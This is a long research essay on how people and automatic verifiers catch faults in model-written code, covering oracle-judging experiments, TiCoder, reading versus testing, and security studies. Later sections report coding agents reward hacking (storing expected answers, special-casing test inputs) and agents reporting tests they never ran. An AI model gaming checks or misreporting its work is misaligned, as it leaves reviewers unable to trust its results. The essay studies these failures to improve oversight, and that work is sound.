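Both tests pass, but the one in the bottom row records the fault as correct behaviour. A person will notice this only by adding 4, 5, 6 and 7. Similarly, a generator given the faulty letter-pair function would write a test that expects "na" for "banana".

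The researchers' first report on this problem, *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests* (2017), describes an experiment with 54 master's students who had taken a course on testing. Thirty worked on NBitcoin, a Bitcoin library, and 24 on Math.NET, a library for numerical calculations. The researchers planted three faults in each library and generated tests from the faulty code with IntelliTest, a Microsoft tool. Each student had up to about an hour to mark 15 tests as right or wrong according to the comments that described the code. Students could run the tests and step through them in a debugger.

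| Average share of tests | NBitcoin | Math.NET |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expected answers that students approved | 23% | 40% |
| Right expected answers that students rejected | 20% | 23% |

Across both libraries, the median student approved 33% of the wrong answers and rejected 25% of the right ones. Only two of the 54 students judged all 15 tests correctly. Students approved significantly more wrong answers on Math.NET (p = 0.045), where the faults were in other parts of the library and students had to trace the code further to find them. The libraries differed in other ways too, so the location of the faults may not explain the difference.

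Honfi and Micskei later repeated the experiment with two more libraries, which brought the total to 106 participants. The median share of misjudged tests was 20%, with a range of 14% to 33%.

Several of the hardest tests checked behaviour that the comments did not specify. One Math.NET test asked for the factorial of 171, which is too large for the library to store. The documentation warned that such numbers overflow but did not explain what the function would return. It returned infinity, as the library's developers intended, and many students marked this as wrong, probably because they expected an error. In an NBitcoin test, the code correctly raised an error that the comment did not mention, and more students misjudged this test than got it right. One student complained about having to judge a test "when it tests an unspecified case".

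Missing errors may be even harder to notice. If a function returns an ordinary value for an input it should reject, the generated test asserts that value and passes, so nothing looks unusual. Generators also differ in how they treat errors. EvoSuite, a test generator for Java, turns every error it observes into a passing test, so a passing test may record a crash. Reviewers can't interpret a generated test's result without knowing how the tool treats errors.

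Wrongly rejecting correct answers is also a problem. Suppose that 10 of 100 generated tests contain a wrong answer and that a reviewer makes mistakes at the median rates from the first experiment. The reviewer would approve about 3 of the 10 wrong answers and reject about 22 of the 90 right ones. Only about 7 of the 29 or so rejected tests would point to a real fault. Reviewing all 100 tests would take more than three hours, since the students took about two minutes per test on average.

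One fault may appear in several tests, and a reviewer needs to recognise it in only one of them. If the reviewer had a one-in-three chance of missing it each time and the misses were independent, they would miss it in all three of three tests about 4% of the time. But someone who misunderstands the requirement will probably make the same mistake each time. The same students gave very similar verdicts on two NBitcoin tests with very similar code and names, which suggests that reviewers do repeat their mistakes.

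Programming experience made no significant difference, and students with one to two years of work experience rejected more correct answers (27%) than those with less than six months (16%). This difference came from comparing many groups after the fact, so it may not appear in other studies. The participants were all students working on unfamiliar code. A professional who knows a project well could do better, though many people who review model-written code are also seeing it for the first time.

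These results matter for other studies of generated tests, which usually credit a test with finding a fault if it passes on the faulty program and fails on a correct one. A reviewer has no correct program, so they see only the pass. Honfi and Micskei point out that most experiments ignore this difference, although Fraser and colleagues raised it in an experiment that compared manual testing with testing supported by EvoSuite. Honfi and Micskei also describe two earlier studies with similar findings. In one, people struggled to judge properties that a tool had inferred from a program's behaviour. In the other, online workers recognised some wrong expected answers but misjudged several harder ones.

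Honfi and Micskei suggest that test generators could write "observed" instead of the usual keyword "assert", which implies that someone has decided what the answer should be. Reviewers would then know where the value came from, but the experiments did not test whether this would improve their judgement.

### Questions about the model's candidate programs

A language model can propose an expected answer before anyone has chosen a program. In TiCoder, a tool that Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) present in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, the model writes several candidate programs and several tests from the user's description. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate, shows the user the most informative test, and asks whether its expected answer is right. It then removes the candidates whose results conflict with the user's answer.

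To rank the tests, TiCoder counts the candidates that pass and fail each one, then divides the smaller number by the larger. A test that splits the candidates evenly scores 1, and a test that they all pass or all fail scores 0. TiCoder excludes candidates that crash on a test from that test's counts.

Suppose a model writes five candidates for the letter-pair task. Two return the last tied pair, one returns the first tied pair, and two correctly return the alphabetically first. Here is how three possible tests would score:

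| Test | Candidates that pass | Candidates that fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "abab" gives "ab" | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| "cab" gives "ab" | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| "banana" gives "an" | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |

TiCoder would ask about "banana" first. If the user says that "an" is right, it discards the two candidates that return the last tied pair. The input "cab" then splits the remaining three two to one, and another yes removes the one that returns the first tied pair. Both remaining candidates are correct, and the user has not had to read the code or think of testing a tie.

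This depends on the model producing candidates that behave differently. If all five candidates returned the last tied pair, every test would score zero, and TiCoder would have no basis for choosing a test that contains a tie. The method is therefore good at exposing requirements that the model interprets in several ways, but it does little to catch a mistake that appears in every candidate.

The highest-scoring test may also have no right answer. One task asked for the ratio of zeros to non-zeros in a list, and the highest-scoring test used an empty list. Of 80 candidates, 8 passed the test, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The task description did not cover empty lists, and the benchmark's reference program crashed on them too. The user can answer that the case is undefined, but TiCoder then removes no candidates.

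### The user study of TiCoder

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the idea with 15 programmers, nine from universities and six from industry. Each person did three tasks, each with a different assistant. Each task had five candidate programs, one correct and four with faults that GPT-3.5 had produced. Participants had up to 15 minutes to decide which program, if any, was correct, and they could copy the programs into their own programming environment and run them.

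The control assistant showed all five programs. Another first showed two tests and asked the participant whether each expected answer was right. The third showed only the inputs from those tests and asked the participant for the expected answers. The second and third assistants then removed programs inconsistent with the participant's responses, so someone who judged both tests correctly had three or four programs left.

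| Average result | Control | Judge the model's answer | Supply the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Time per task | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0 to 100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Confidence (0 to 20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

People who judged the model's answers did significantly better than the control group (p = 0.001). People who supplied the answers did not do significantly better than the control group, but the paper reports no significant difference between the two groups. Both groups reported significantly less mental load than the control group. The differences in time and confidence were not significant.

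These results are hard to interpret mainly because the tests both gave participants a concrete example of what the program should do and removed some of the wrong programs. Even someone guessing at random has a better chance of choosing correctly from three or four programs than from five.

A rough calculation shows how much removal alone could explain. In the control condition, 60% of the verdicts were wrong. If these mistakes were spread evenly over the four faulty programs, removing one or two of the programs would eliminate between a quarter and a half of the mistakes. If everyone affected then chose the correct program, correctness would rise from 0.40 to between 0.55 and 0.70. That range includes the 0.64 for people who supplied answers but is below the 0.84 for people who judged them.

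The assumption of an even spread has some support. On one task, three people in the control condition chose a wrong program, and each chose a different one. But the numbers are small, and the removed programs might have been the most tempting ones on other tasks. A fairer comparison would need two groups that the study didn't have, one that saw the tests with all five programs left in place and one that saw no tests but had the same programs removed.

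The examples themselves seem to have helped. One task asked for the largest product of an increasing run of neighbouring numbers in a list, and this description confused several people. The interviewer deliberately gave participants in the control condition no examples, and they struggled to phrase their questions until they came up with one of their own. People who had seen the model's tests could point to one and ask about it.

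Running the programs did not guarantee success in the control condition. Of the three people who chose wrongly on the task mentioned above, one ran nothing, and two wrote tests that did not expose the fault. On another task, two people tested only the programs they already thought were likely to be right. One participant did well with all three assistants by working through each program mentally, predicting its fault, and then running it to check the prediction. Across all participants, however, spending longer on a task was not associated with a better verdict.

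### Judging an answer and supplying one

One task was to find the smallest number, counting up from 0, that was missing from a sorted list of integers. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. When the assistant showed the test with 0 as the expected answer, every participant agreed it was right. When it showed only the list and asked for the answer, half of the participants gave 3.

Those who answered 3 probably looked for the first gap between the numbers in the list and forgot to start from 0. Seeing the proposed answer may have led people to reread the description and notice words they would otherwise have missed. If so, the model's proposal helped them understand the task.

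Another explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a value one has already seen. Some participants may have agreed with 0 because it was on the screen and they could find a reason for it. Nobody saw a test with 3 as the answer, so the study can't show whether they would have agreed with that too, though Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that they might have. Half of the people without a proposed answer arrived at 3 by themselves, so many participants would have been ready to accept the same mistake from a model.

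Another task gives some evidence that reviewers don't simply agree with the answers they are shown. The program had to accept two groups of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, and both of the model's tests had the wrong expected answer. One listed "Hello_world" as a string the program should accept. Everyone who saw the proposed answers rejected them, and four out of five of those who had to supply the answers themselves did so correctly.

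This error was easier to catch because the capital letter plainly breaks the rule. The two forms of the question were also almost the same, since the function returns only true or false and anyone who rejects "true" has in effect supplied "false". With a number, a person can reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one, or accept it because nothing looks wrong. The results on "Hello_world" therefore don't show what would have happened with a plausible wrong number.

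The groups were also tiny. Fifteen participants were divided among three tasks, leaving about five for each combination of task and assistant, so "half" means two or three people. The example is useful for identifying two ways a proposal can influence a reviewer, but it doesn't measure how often either occurs.

If a participant mistakenly answers 3, TiCoder removes every program that returns 0, including the correct one. The remaining programs all return 3, so running the approved test on them confirms the wrong answer. The participant can recover only by finding another reason to reject all of them. Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that users need to be able to skip a question when they are unsure.

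The researchers also evaluated TiCoder on two sets of programming problems with a simulated user who never made mistakes because it consulted the reference program. On one set, GPT-4's top suggestion was initially correct 67% of the time. This rose to 82% after the user judged one proposed answer, or to 85% if the user supplied one answer instead. Supplying the answer gives the tool more information, so it works better when the user is always right. The real participants did no better when supplying answers, and possibly worse, because they sometimes gave the wrong one.

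A reviewer could combine the two approaches by writing down an answer before looking at the model's. If the reviewer wrote 3 and the model gives 0, at least one answer is wrong, and the reviewer has a reason to reread the description. Agreement is better evidence when the reviewer reached the answer separately, though the reviewer and the model may still have misread the same ambiguous sentence. Neither of TiCoder's assistants worked this way, so the benefit of doing so is untested.

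### Tests and demonstrations from the agent that wrote the code

How a model-written test is produced affects the kind of mistake it can contain. TiCoder's model wrote its tests from the description and an empty function, so it could not copy answers from a faulty program. The "Hello_world" tests were wrong for some other reason. A coding agent that writes tests after finishing the program may misread the task again, or it may run the program and record the output as the expected answer, as a traditional test generator does.

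Suppose an agent submits the letter-pair function with a test that expects "na" for "banana", a log that records a pass, and a screenshot of the result. Even if the function really did return "na" and the test really did pass, the log and screenshot only repeat what was already in the test, and none of the three shows whether "na" is the right answer. A recording of someone using the finished page would have the same weakness if the agent chose which words to type.

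The evidence may also be inaccurate. An agent might report tests it never ran, or describe a version of the program it later changed. A reviewer can check for this with a clean rerun, fetching the submitted files into a fresh environment and running the tests there. If the result matches the report, the submitted program can produce that result without files or settings left over from the agent's session.

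A clean rerun can't correct a bad expected answer, because the agent still chose the inputs and the answers. The "banana" test will pass on any computer, and the C compiler with the table of stored outputs would also pass its visible tests again.

To change that, a reviewer can hide the expected answers in the agent's tests and work out some of them from the specification. This is slower than approving them, and the results for [1, 2, 4, 6] show that people will make mistakes, but a mismatch gives the reviewer something specific to investigate. The reviewer should also add at least one input of their own, since the agent's tests may avoid the case that matters.

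Reviewers benefit from knowing whether an expected answer came from the task description, another program, or the program under review. A number copied from the client's worked example is much stronger evidence than the same number copied from the program's output. Test files often don't record the source, and the test looks the same either way.

### Checking what the program means before checking the code

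Sometimes a reviewer cannot tell whether an output is right. Someone who asks for an analysis of a large set of financial data may have no idea what the final figure should be, but could still say whether the program should skip days with missing prices. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people check such decisions in plain language and leave more of the technical detail to automatic tools. The method takes its name from literate programming, an older practice of writing programs as explanations for human readers.

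A model first writes the program. Fixed rules then translate most of the code into structured English that keeps its conditions, loops and calculations. For the letter-pair function, the rules might produce this line: "If a pair's count is at least as high as the best count so far, that pair becomes the answer." The false comment about alphabetical order would not affect this line, because the rules work from the code itself.

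Next, a model matches parts of the user's request with lines of the description and looks for discrepancies, such as a missing step, an extra one, or a choice the request left open. It shows the user a question about each suspected discrepancy, along with the relevant lines. For the letter-pair function, a useful question would be whether a later pair should replace an earlier one with the same count. The user can accept a suggested change, keep the description as it is, or explain what they meant, and the model revises the code.

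Once the user has approved the description, a model checks that the program uses its libraries properly. A bounded model checker also searches the program's possible runs, up to a set limit, for one that breaks a property in the description.

Yuan and colleagues based the design on a study of about 400 failures in programs written by DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Two experienced programmers judged that 82% to 83% of the failures could be recognised from the plain-language description. The largest group of these, 44% to 47%, came from requests that left something unspecified. For example, a program might silently return a default value when the user expected an error message.

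These figures measure how often the description contained the necessary information, not how often a reviewer would notice it. The two programmers had the failing test and the error message, so they knew what to look for, whereas a reviewer of a new program would not.

In a small user study, eight participants, four with professional programming experience and four with little, worked on eight tasks that the model had initially got wrong. Each person used four methods, including the new one and TiCoder, with two tasks per method. Participants rated the new method highest for finding problems, understanding the code and confidence in using it. It also balanced correctness and time well on longer programs, but it slowed people down on short ones.

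The larger gains that Yuan and colleagues report come from simulated users. The share of programs that passed all their tests rose from 29–73% to 65–94%, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The simulated user was a model that could see the reference solution but could only answer the questions put to it. People who compared its answers with those of real participants found them reasonably similar, but the participants had only eight tasks and no reference solution to consult.

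The number of questions could be a problem in practice. With GPT-5.4, the method produced about nine questions per task on general programming problems and 86 on programs that reproduce strategies from finance papers. Roughly a third of the general programming questions and 45% of the finance questions led to no change in the code. Someone who has to answer 86 questions may start accepting the suggested changes without much thought. The study did not measure this form of over-reliance.

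The questions also depend on what the model detects. Yuan and colleagues found that, on the finance tasks, the method still missed problems that required specialist knowledge, such as a strategy using information that would not have been available at the time. If the model doesn't flag a questionable choice and the user doesn't recognise it, the user will probably approve it. TiCoder has the same weakness, because a mistake shared by every candidate raises no question.

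In another failed task, the request was to delete certain files and record their names in a log. The benchmark's test required the program to use Python's standard logging module, which was not in the request. A reviewer who approved a program that wrote the log another way would have been right about the request, but the benchmark counted such a program as wrong. Better questions can uncover what a user wants, but they could not have uncovered this requirement, because it existed only in the benchmark's test.

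A correct answer from the user does not ensure a correct program either. Yuan and colleagues report that the model sometimes failed to carry out a change properly, especially one that affected several parts of the code. The description also relies on a model for library calls, because fixed rules can't turn all of them into readable English. The researchers did not separately test how faithful the descriptions were. A description might say that the program "sorts the records by date" when the library call sorts the dates as text, which would put 10 March before 2 March. A reviewer who approves that sentence could still catch the mistake by running the program on those two dates.

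## Do reading and running catch different mistakes?

Reading code and running it tend to reveal different faults, but experiments disagree about which reveals more. In one of the largest comparisons, *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985), 74 people looked for faults in human-written programs by reading some and testing others.

### Reading and testing small programs

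Of the 74 participants, 42 were advanced students at the University of Maryland. The other 32 were professionals at NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation who developed ground software for satellites. One program formatted text, one plotted points, one handled short lists of numbers and one maintained a database of references. The longest had 365 lines. The four programs contained 34 faults in total, more than half of them made by the original programmers.

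Each person examined three programs, using a different technique on each. In code reading, they had the specification and the source but could not run the program. They worked out what each small piece did, built up a description of the whole program, and compared it with the specification. In functional testing, they had the specification but not the source. They chose typical and boundary inputs, ran the program and looked for wrong results. In structural testing, they used the source to write tests that executed every statement, then received the specification to judge the outputs.

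The letter-pair function shows how the techniques differ. A code reader would describe its second loop as "return the last pair with the highest count". The specification requires the alphabetically first such pair, so the reader can find the fault without thinking of an input. A functional tester has to try a string in which pairs tie for the highest count and the last of them isn't alphabetically first. A structural tester could stop after "abab", which executes every statement but gives the right answer.

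| Group | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | 4.1 faults (1.9 per hour) | 4.5 (1.6) | 3.3 (1.4) |
| 13 students | 3.0 (0.6) | 3.8 (1.2) | 3.1 (1.2) |
| 32 professionals | 5.1 (3.3) | 4.5 (1.8) | 3.3 (1.8) |

Only the professionals did best by reading, even though most of their experience was with functional testing. On average, they found 1.24 more faults per program by reading than by testing, with the two kinds of testing averaged together (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.75). Much of that lead came from the poor results of structural testing, since functional testing was only about 0.6 faults behind reading. Reading had a clearer lead in faults found per hour, although individual rates varied widely. Readers had also located each fault in the code, which testers would still have had to do.

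In the larger student group, reading and functional testing found similar numbers of faults, and structural testing found fewer. The differences in the smaller group were not significant.

The most experienced professionals found 5.0 faults per program on average, compared with 3.9 for the least experienced. The choice of program made a bigger difference. Professionals found 5.2 of the 7 faults in the list program but only 3.4 of the 12 in the database program.

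Testers in the experiment missed faults for two reasons. On average, their inputs made only 68% of a program's faults visible in the output, and the testers noticed only about 70% of those. Better inputs would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

Across all three techniques, the professionals thought they had found 75% of the faults on average, but they had found about 50%. Code readers' estimates correlated closely with their actual results (0.79), while functional testers' estimates did not correlate with theirs. The professionals still preferred functional testing because they believed it was the most effective technique.

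### Which faults each technique found

Basili and Selby also sorted the faults by type. This table gives the average share that participants found:

| Type of fault | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: the program takes the wrong branch | 43% | 67% | 49% |
| Interface: one part relies wrongly on another | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Computation: a wrong calculation | 71% | 64% | 59% |
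| Omission: something is missing from the code | 56% | 61% | 39% |

The first three rows classify faults by what went wrong. The last row uses a separate classification, so a fault can be both an omission and one of the other types.

Functional testing found significantly more control faults than the other techniques, and reading found significantly more interface faults. Structural testing did worst on omissions, as one would expect, because a test designed to execute existing statements does not show that one is missing. Participants' tests executed 97% of statements on average, but participants who covered more code did not find more faults.

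The result for interface faults may depend heavily on the list program, which contained six of the 13. All six seem to come from one mismatch in its source. The routine that creates an empty list sets an end marker to 0, while the other routines treat 1 as empty. A reader who notices this can report several faults at once, whereas a tester would need to try a list with one element and another with too many. These six are also edge cases, so the figures do not show that reading is better at catching misuse of an outside library.

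The programs had no explanatory comments. Basili and Selby describe this as the worst case for reading, since helpful comments would probably have improved the readers' results. Model-written code usually has comments, but these can mislead reviewers, as the one in the letter-pair function does. The experiment's readers had to rely on the code, so their judgement was more independent of the author's account.

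Other experiments have not consistently shown that reading is better. Basili and Selby describe one by Hetzel in which reading was less effective than functional testing, and one by Myers in which testing and three-person code reviews were equally effective but the reviews cost more. They note that both experiments used reading methods different from their own. Later experiments with similar aims, by Kamsties and Lott, Macdonald and Miller, and Juristo and Vegas, did not consistently reproduce the advantage for reading. *A comparison of software verification techniques*, a NASA report, does rank reading as the most effective and cheapest technique, but it appears to describe the same professionals Basili and Selby studied, so it should not count as separate support.

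### How much security findings overlap

To decide whether both reading and testing are worth the time, a reviewer needs to know how many of the faults found by testing would also have been found by reading. The averages above do not show this overlap, but several studies of security flaws measured it.

Finifter and Wagner (2011), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, examined nine versions of a small community website. A different professional team had written each version in 30 hours, using Perl, PHP or Java. Finifter read the source code, which took him between 99 and 256 minutes per version, and built an attack to confirm each flaw he suspected. The researchers also used an automatic black-box tool, which attacks a running site without access to its source, and checked its findings by hand.

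The two methods found 91 vulnerabilities in total. Reading found 52 that the tool missed, the tool found 20 that the reader missed, and both found the other 19. Of those 19, 18 were in one program that had no protection against malicious scripts. In the other eight programs, the methods had only one of 58 vulnerabilities in common.

Only reading revealed insecure password storage, which affected seven of the nine programs. A site that stores passwords as plain text can accept and reject logins just as a safe one does, so using the site doesn't expose the problem. Only reading found weak session management (how a site keeps track of who is logged in) and missing protection against forged requests. The reader also found more ways around login and permission checks.

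Each method did better on some kinds of injection, in which a program treats a user's input as a command or script. The tool found more database injection flaws, though there were only four in total. It also found more places where a site immediately sends an attacker's script back to the browser. Reading found more cases where the site stores the script and runs it later for other visitors.

Eight of the 20 flaws the reader missed were in framework code (the ready-made libraries each site is built on), which he had not examined. For another eight, he had found a similar flaw elsewhere in the same program, so he probably knew what to look for but overlooked it. Running the site therefore caught both flaws in code he hadn't read and flaws he had overlooked. Because the study had only one reader, it can't show how much the overlap between the flaws found by reading and by running would vary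 from person to person.

Austin, Holmgreen and Williams (2013), in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, applied four techniques to three health-record systems. Two were forms of manual penetration testing, in which a person attacks the running program, either by following written test cases (systematic testing) or by improvising (exploratory testing). The other two were automatic penetration testing, in which a tool makes the attacks, and static analysis of the source code.

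The techniques found largely different vulnerabilities. Systematic testing found the most design flaws, such as a missing login check. Static analysis found the most coding mistakes, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Automatic penetration testing found the most vulnerabilities per hour, but the researchers counted only the time they spent reviewing possible vulnerabilities, not setup time.

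Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a medical records system with nearly four million lines of code. They used two tools for each automatic technique and drew on work by students in a security course.

| Technique | Vulnerabilities found | Found by no other technique | More severe |
|---|---|---|---|
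| Systematic manual testing | 37 | 11 | 32 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 157 | 165 |
| Automatic penetration testing | 23 | 13 | 17 |
| Static analysis | 823 | 822 | 142 |

Only 30 of the 1,033 vulnerabilities were found by more than one technique. The three techniques that ran the program found only one of the vulnerabilities that static analysis found. The paper's text gives different totals in places, including 229 for exploratory testing, but the overlap is tiny with those totals too.

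The totals exaggerate the lead of static analysis. They include 220 cases where it flagged functions that did not specify which types of web request could call them, all of which the researchers judged to be low risk. Exploratory testing found more of the severe vulnerabilities, including 119 of the 150 severe injection flaws. About 100 of those 119 involved scripts that the site would run in a user's browser, and students found them all within a short period. Different testers or more varied attacks could have produced quite different numbers.

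Elder and colleagues also disagree with Austin and colleagues about speed. In the newer study, people attacking the program found vulnerabilities at least as quickly as the automatic techniques did. One automatic penetration-testing tool raised 2,862 alerts, of which 265 were real. Most of the false alerts came from a single rule, so better configuration could have reduced them, but a person still had to check the alerts.

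Nobody in Elder and colleagues' study read the source by hand, because the system was too large. Static analysis is an imperfect substitute for a human reader, since a tool checks for known patterns with little information about what a particular program should do. In Finifter and Wagner's study, a person read the code, but a tool ran the program. None of these studies compares a person who reads the code with one who runs it, so they provide only indirect evidence about how the two kinds of human review overlap.

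### Maintainers' reviews of patches that passed their tests

METR's experiment with maintainers is closer to a review of model-written code. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the automatic tests, after allowing for noise in their decisions. They had no tests to run, so their verdicts probably came mainly from reading. The experiment therefore gives an idea of what a reader can add after code has passed automatic tests.

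The patches addressed 95 issues in scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 265 that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch. It also removed stray debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, both of which favoured the models.

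Before the correction for noise, the models' acceptance rates were between one-third and one-half of their test scores. METR then counted a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human-written patches met this looser standard, but the models' scores still fell by roughly half. This suggests that many of the rejected patches needed more than a small fix.

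METR sorted the rejections mainly into functional faults, damage to other code, and poor quality, which included code that was too long or ignored the project's standards. METR's text does not give exact figures for each reason, so it is unclear how much of the problem was incorrect behaviour. Missing documentation was not a separate category.

The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also reported more functional faults in patches that had passed. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than Anthropic's models. These models are now old, and the mix may differ for newer ones.

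Wang and colleagues estimated that 11% to 31% of passing patches behaved incorrectly, and Yu and colleagues estimated about 20%. METR's maintainers rejected a larger share than any of these estimates, so many of their objections may have been about quality. But the studies used different patches, and maintainers may recognise faults that generated tests miss. Maintainers can also be mistaken, and METR does not report running the patches to confirm the functional faults the maintainers described.

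Tests can also reject good code. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed", and OpenAI warns that tests taken from a project's own changes can be too strict. METR saw little sign of this in its sample. Maintainers reviewed patches that failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue.

For a smaller study in 2025, METR had its own staff review one model's work on 18 tasks. The human-written solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the newer study. The newer result may therefore be weak evidence about large changes, where a reader has much more to understand and a tester has more features to try.

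In both studies, the models had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR also expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. The high rejection rate therefore measures how much work remained after the tests passed, not what the models could achieve with feedback.

### Which format suits which fault

The table combines these results with evidence from earlier sections. Much of the evidence comes from human-written code, and few of the studies compared the formats directly. "Reasoning alone" marks claims that no experiment described here has tested.

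| Fault | Format that tends to expose it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong edge case | Boundary tests chosen from the specification, or fuzzing against a property | Functional testing found 67% of control faults and reading 43% (Basili and Selby). Developers also say property-based testing found bugs that other methods missed (Goldstein and colleagues). |
| Wrong API use (misuse of a library's functions) | Reading the code alongside the library's documentation | Reasoning alone. Running the code shows the mistake only if it affects something the reviewer observes. |
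| Missing requirement | Reading or functional testing, with the specification at hand | Reading found 56% of omissions and functional testing 61% (Basili and Selby). If the specification also leaves out the requirement, using the finished program may reveal it (reasoning alone). |
| Injection flaw | Attacking the running program, and also reading for stored scripts | Exploratory attacks found 119 of 150 severe flaws (Elder and colleagues). Reading found more stored scripts than a black-box tool did (Finifter and Wagner). |
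| Weak cryptography | Reading | Only reading revealed insecure password storage (Finifter and Wagner). Static analysis found four of six cryptographic flaws, while each technique that ran the program found one (Elder and colleagues). |
| Special-casing of test inputs | Running new inputs, or reading the code for stored answers | Held-out tests exposed the compiler with stored answers (Zhao and colleagues). Stored answers confused some people who read the code (Tang and colleagues). |
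| Poor maintainability | Reading | Maintainers rejected some patches for poor quality after they had passed their tests (METR). Running the code would rarely reveal this (reasoning alone). |

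## Does running the code make the reviewer's errors independent of the automatic verifier's?

Running the code does not by itself make the reviewer's errors independent of the verifier's. Both may miss the same fault because both apply a wrong interpretation of the task or because the fault is hard to trigger. The more their misses overlap, the less human review adds to automatic verification.

### How often both checks miss

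Suppose the verifier accepts a fraction a of all wrong programs, and the reviewer would accept a fraction b of them. If their misses are independent, both accept a fraction ab. In general, the fraction is

ab + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

The second term is the covariance of their misses, and r is the correlation. It is 0 when the misses are independent and positive when the reviewer is more likely to miss what the verifier missed. With a = 20% and b = 30%, ab is 6% and the square root is 0.183, which gives these results:

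| Correlation | Wrong programs that both accept | Share of the verifier's misses that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| −0.33 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 6% | 70% |
| 0.25 | about 11% | 47% |
| 0.5 | about 15% | 24% |
| 0.76 | 20% | 0% |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes possible with these two miss rates. Out of 100 wrong programs, the verifier lets 20 through. An independent reviewer stops 14 of those, while a reviewer whose misses correlate with the verifier's at 0.5 stops about 5. Both reviewers accept 30 of the 100 wrong programs, so a trial on all 100 would give them the same score. Wen and colleagues' false acceptance rates can't distinguish such reviewers either, because the rates came from a mixed set of programs.

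The reviewer's and verifier's misses can be correlated even if the reviewer knows nothing about the verifier and never sees the model's comments. Suppose half of the wrong programs have obvious faults and half have subtle ones. The verifier accepts none of the obvious ones and 40% of the subtle ones, while the reviewer accepts 10% and 50%. Their overall miss rates are then 20% and 30%. Even if they err independently within each half, both accept 20% of the subtle programs, or 10% of the total. The reviewer therefore catches only half of the verifier's misses, rather than the 70% expected if their misses were independent overall.

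This overlap between the reviewer's errors and the verifier's comes from the faults themselves, so a reviewer who works the same way as the verifier will not remove it by being more careful. It shrinks if the reviewer uses a method that finds different faults, as when reading the code and running it found different faults in the security studies.

### Where shared errors come from

The reviewer and the verifier may misread the same specification. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write eight candidate programs per round for 12 rounds. An automatic evaluator picked the two best from each round as starting points for the next. Half of its score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, that read the code. One task was to merge intervals, including those that touch. The winning program also merged (1, 2) with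 (3, 4), which do not touch. The judge cited the line responsible as a reason for a perfect score. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 candidates scored highly but failed held-out tests.

Running this program would probably not have corrected the judge, because the output (1, 4) is what someone with that misreading expects. Execution doesn't correct a misreading that the reviewer shares with the verifier unless the reviewer knows from another source what the answer should be.

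Obvious inputs are another source of shared error. The visible test used (1, 2) and (2, 3), which the correct and faulty programs both merge, and many reviewers would choose something similar. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, two easy tests predicted a reviewer's verdict almost as well as another reviewer's verdict did. Running the code does not fix this problem either if the reviewer picks the inputs by habit. Using an input generator can remove much of the problem. Gozel's held-out tests exposed the interval fault on the first random case, although this also required a correct oracle.

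A reviewer who runs the code doesn't have to trust the model's comments about what it does. But rerunning the model's tests repeats the verifier's evidence, and seeing them pass again can make the reviewer more confident without good reason. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes a similar mistake by a model called Astra that wrote automatic checks. It examined 16 of Astra's checks that rejected valid solutions. Astra had tried eight of them only on solutions the check already allowed, so the trial could not reveal that the check was too strict. The researchers chose these cases deliberately, so they don't show how common the mistake is.

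A program can also run without doing its job. *More with Less* (2026) reports on scientific programs that models translated for parallel computers. The first check compiled each program, ran it and looked at its output. Of 999 programs, 117 passed this check but failed a stricter review by another model. The most common reasons were placeholder code (31 cases), numerical errors (28) and skipped verification (25). No person confirmed these verdicts, so the true number may differ.

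Training that rewards passing easy checks is the source of shared error that running code does least to address. It favours programs that pass the tests a reviewer is likely to write, so execution can add to the shared error by making a doubtful reviewer confident. Gozel's experiment repeatedly selected the highest-scoring candidates without any training, and still produced programs that exploited the judge's misreading. When a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was the judge, only 4 of 96 candidates scored highly while failing the held-out tests. Haiku was the better check here because it did not share the misconception. It solved the interval task itself in all three attempts, while Opus solved it in one of three.

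### People, held-out tests and model judges on the same code

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several checks for reward hacking on programs that coding agents wrote for 154 hard contest problems. Reward hacking here means passing tests without solving the problem, for instance by storing the expected answers. Detecting it is a narrower task than judging correctness, because an honest attempt can also be wrong. The agents could see and edit most of the tests, but the researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten.

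Fourteen programs from three commercial agents passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. After human review, the researchers classified ten as hacks or partial solutions that exploited patterns in the tests. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three more partial solutions also passed the held-out tests, which came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps.

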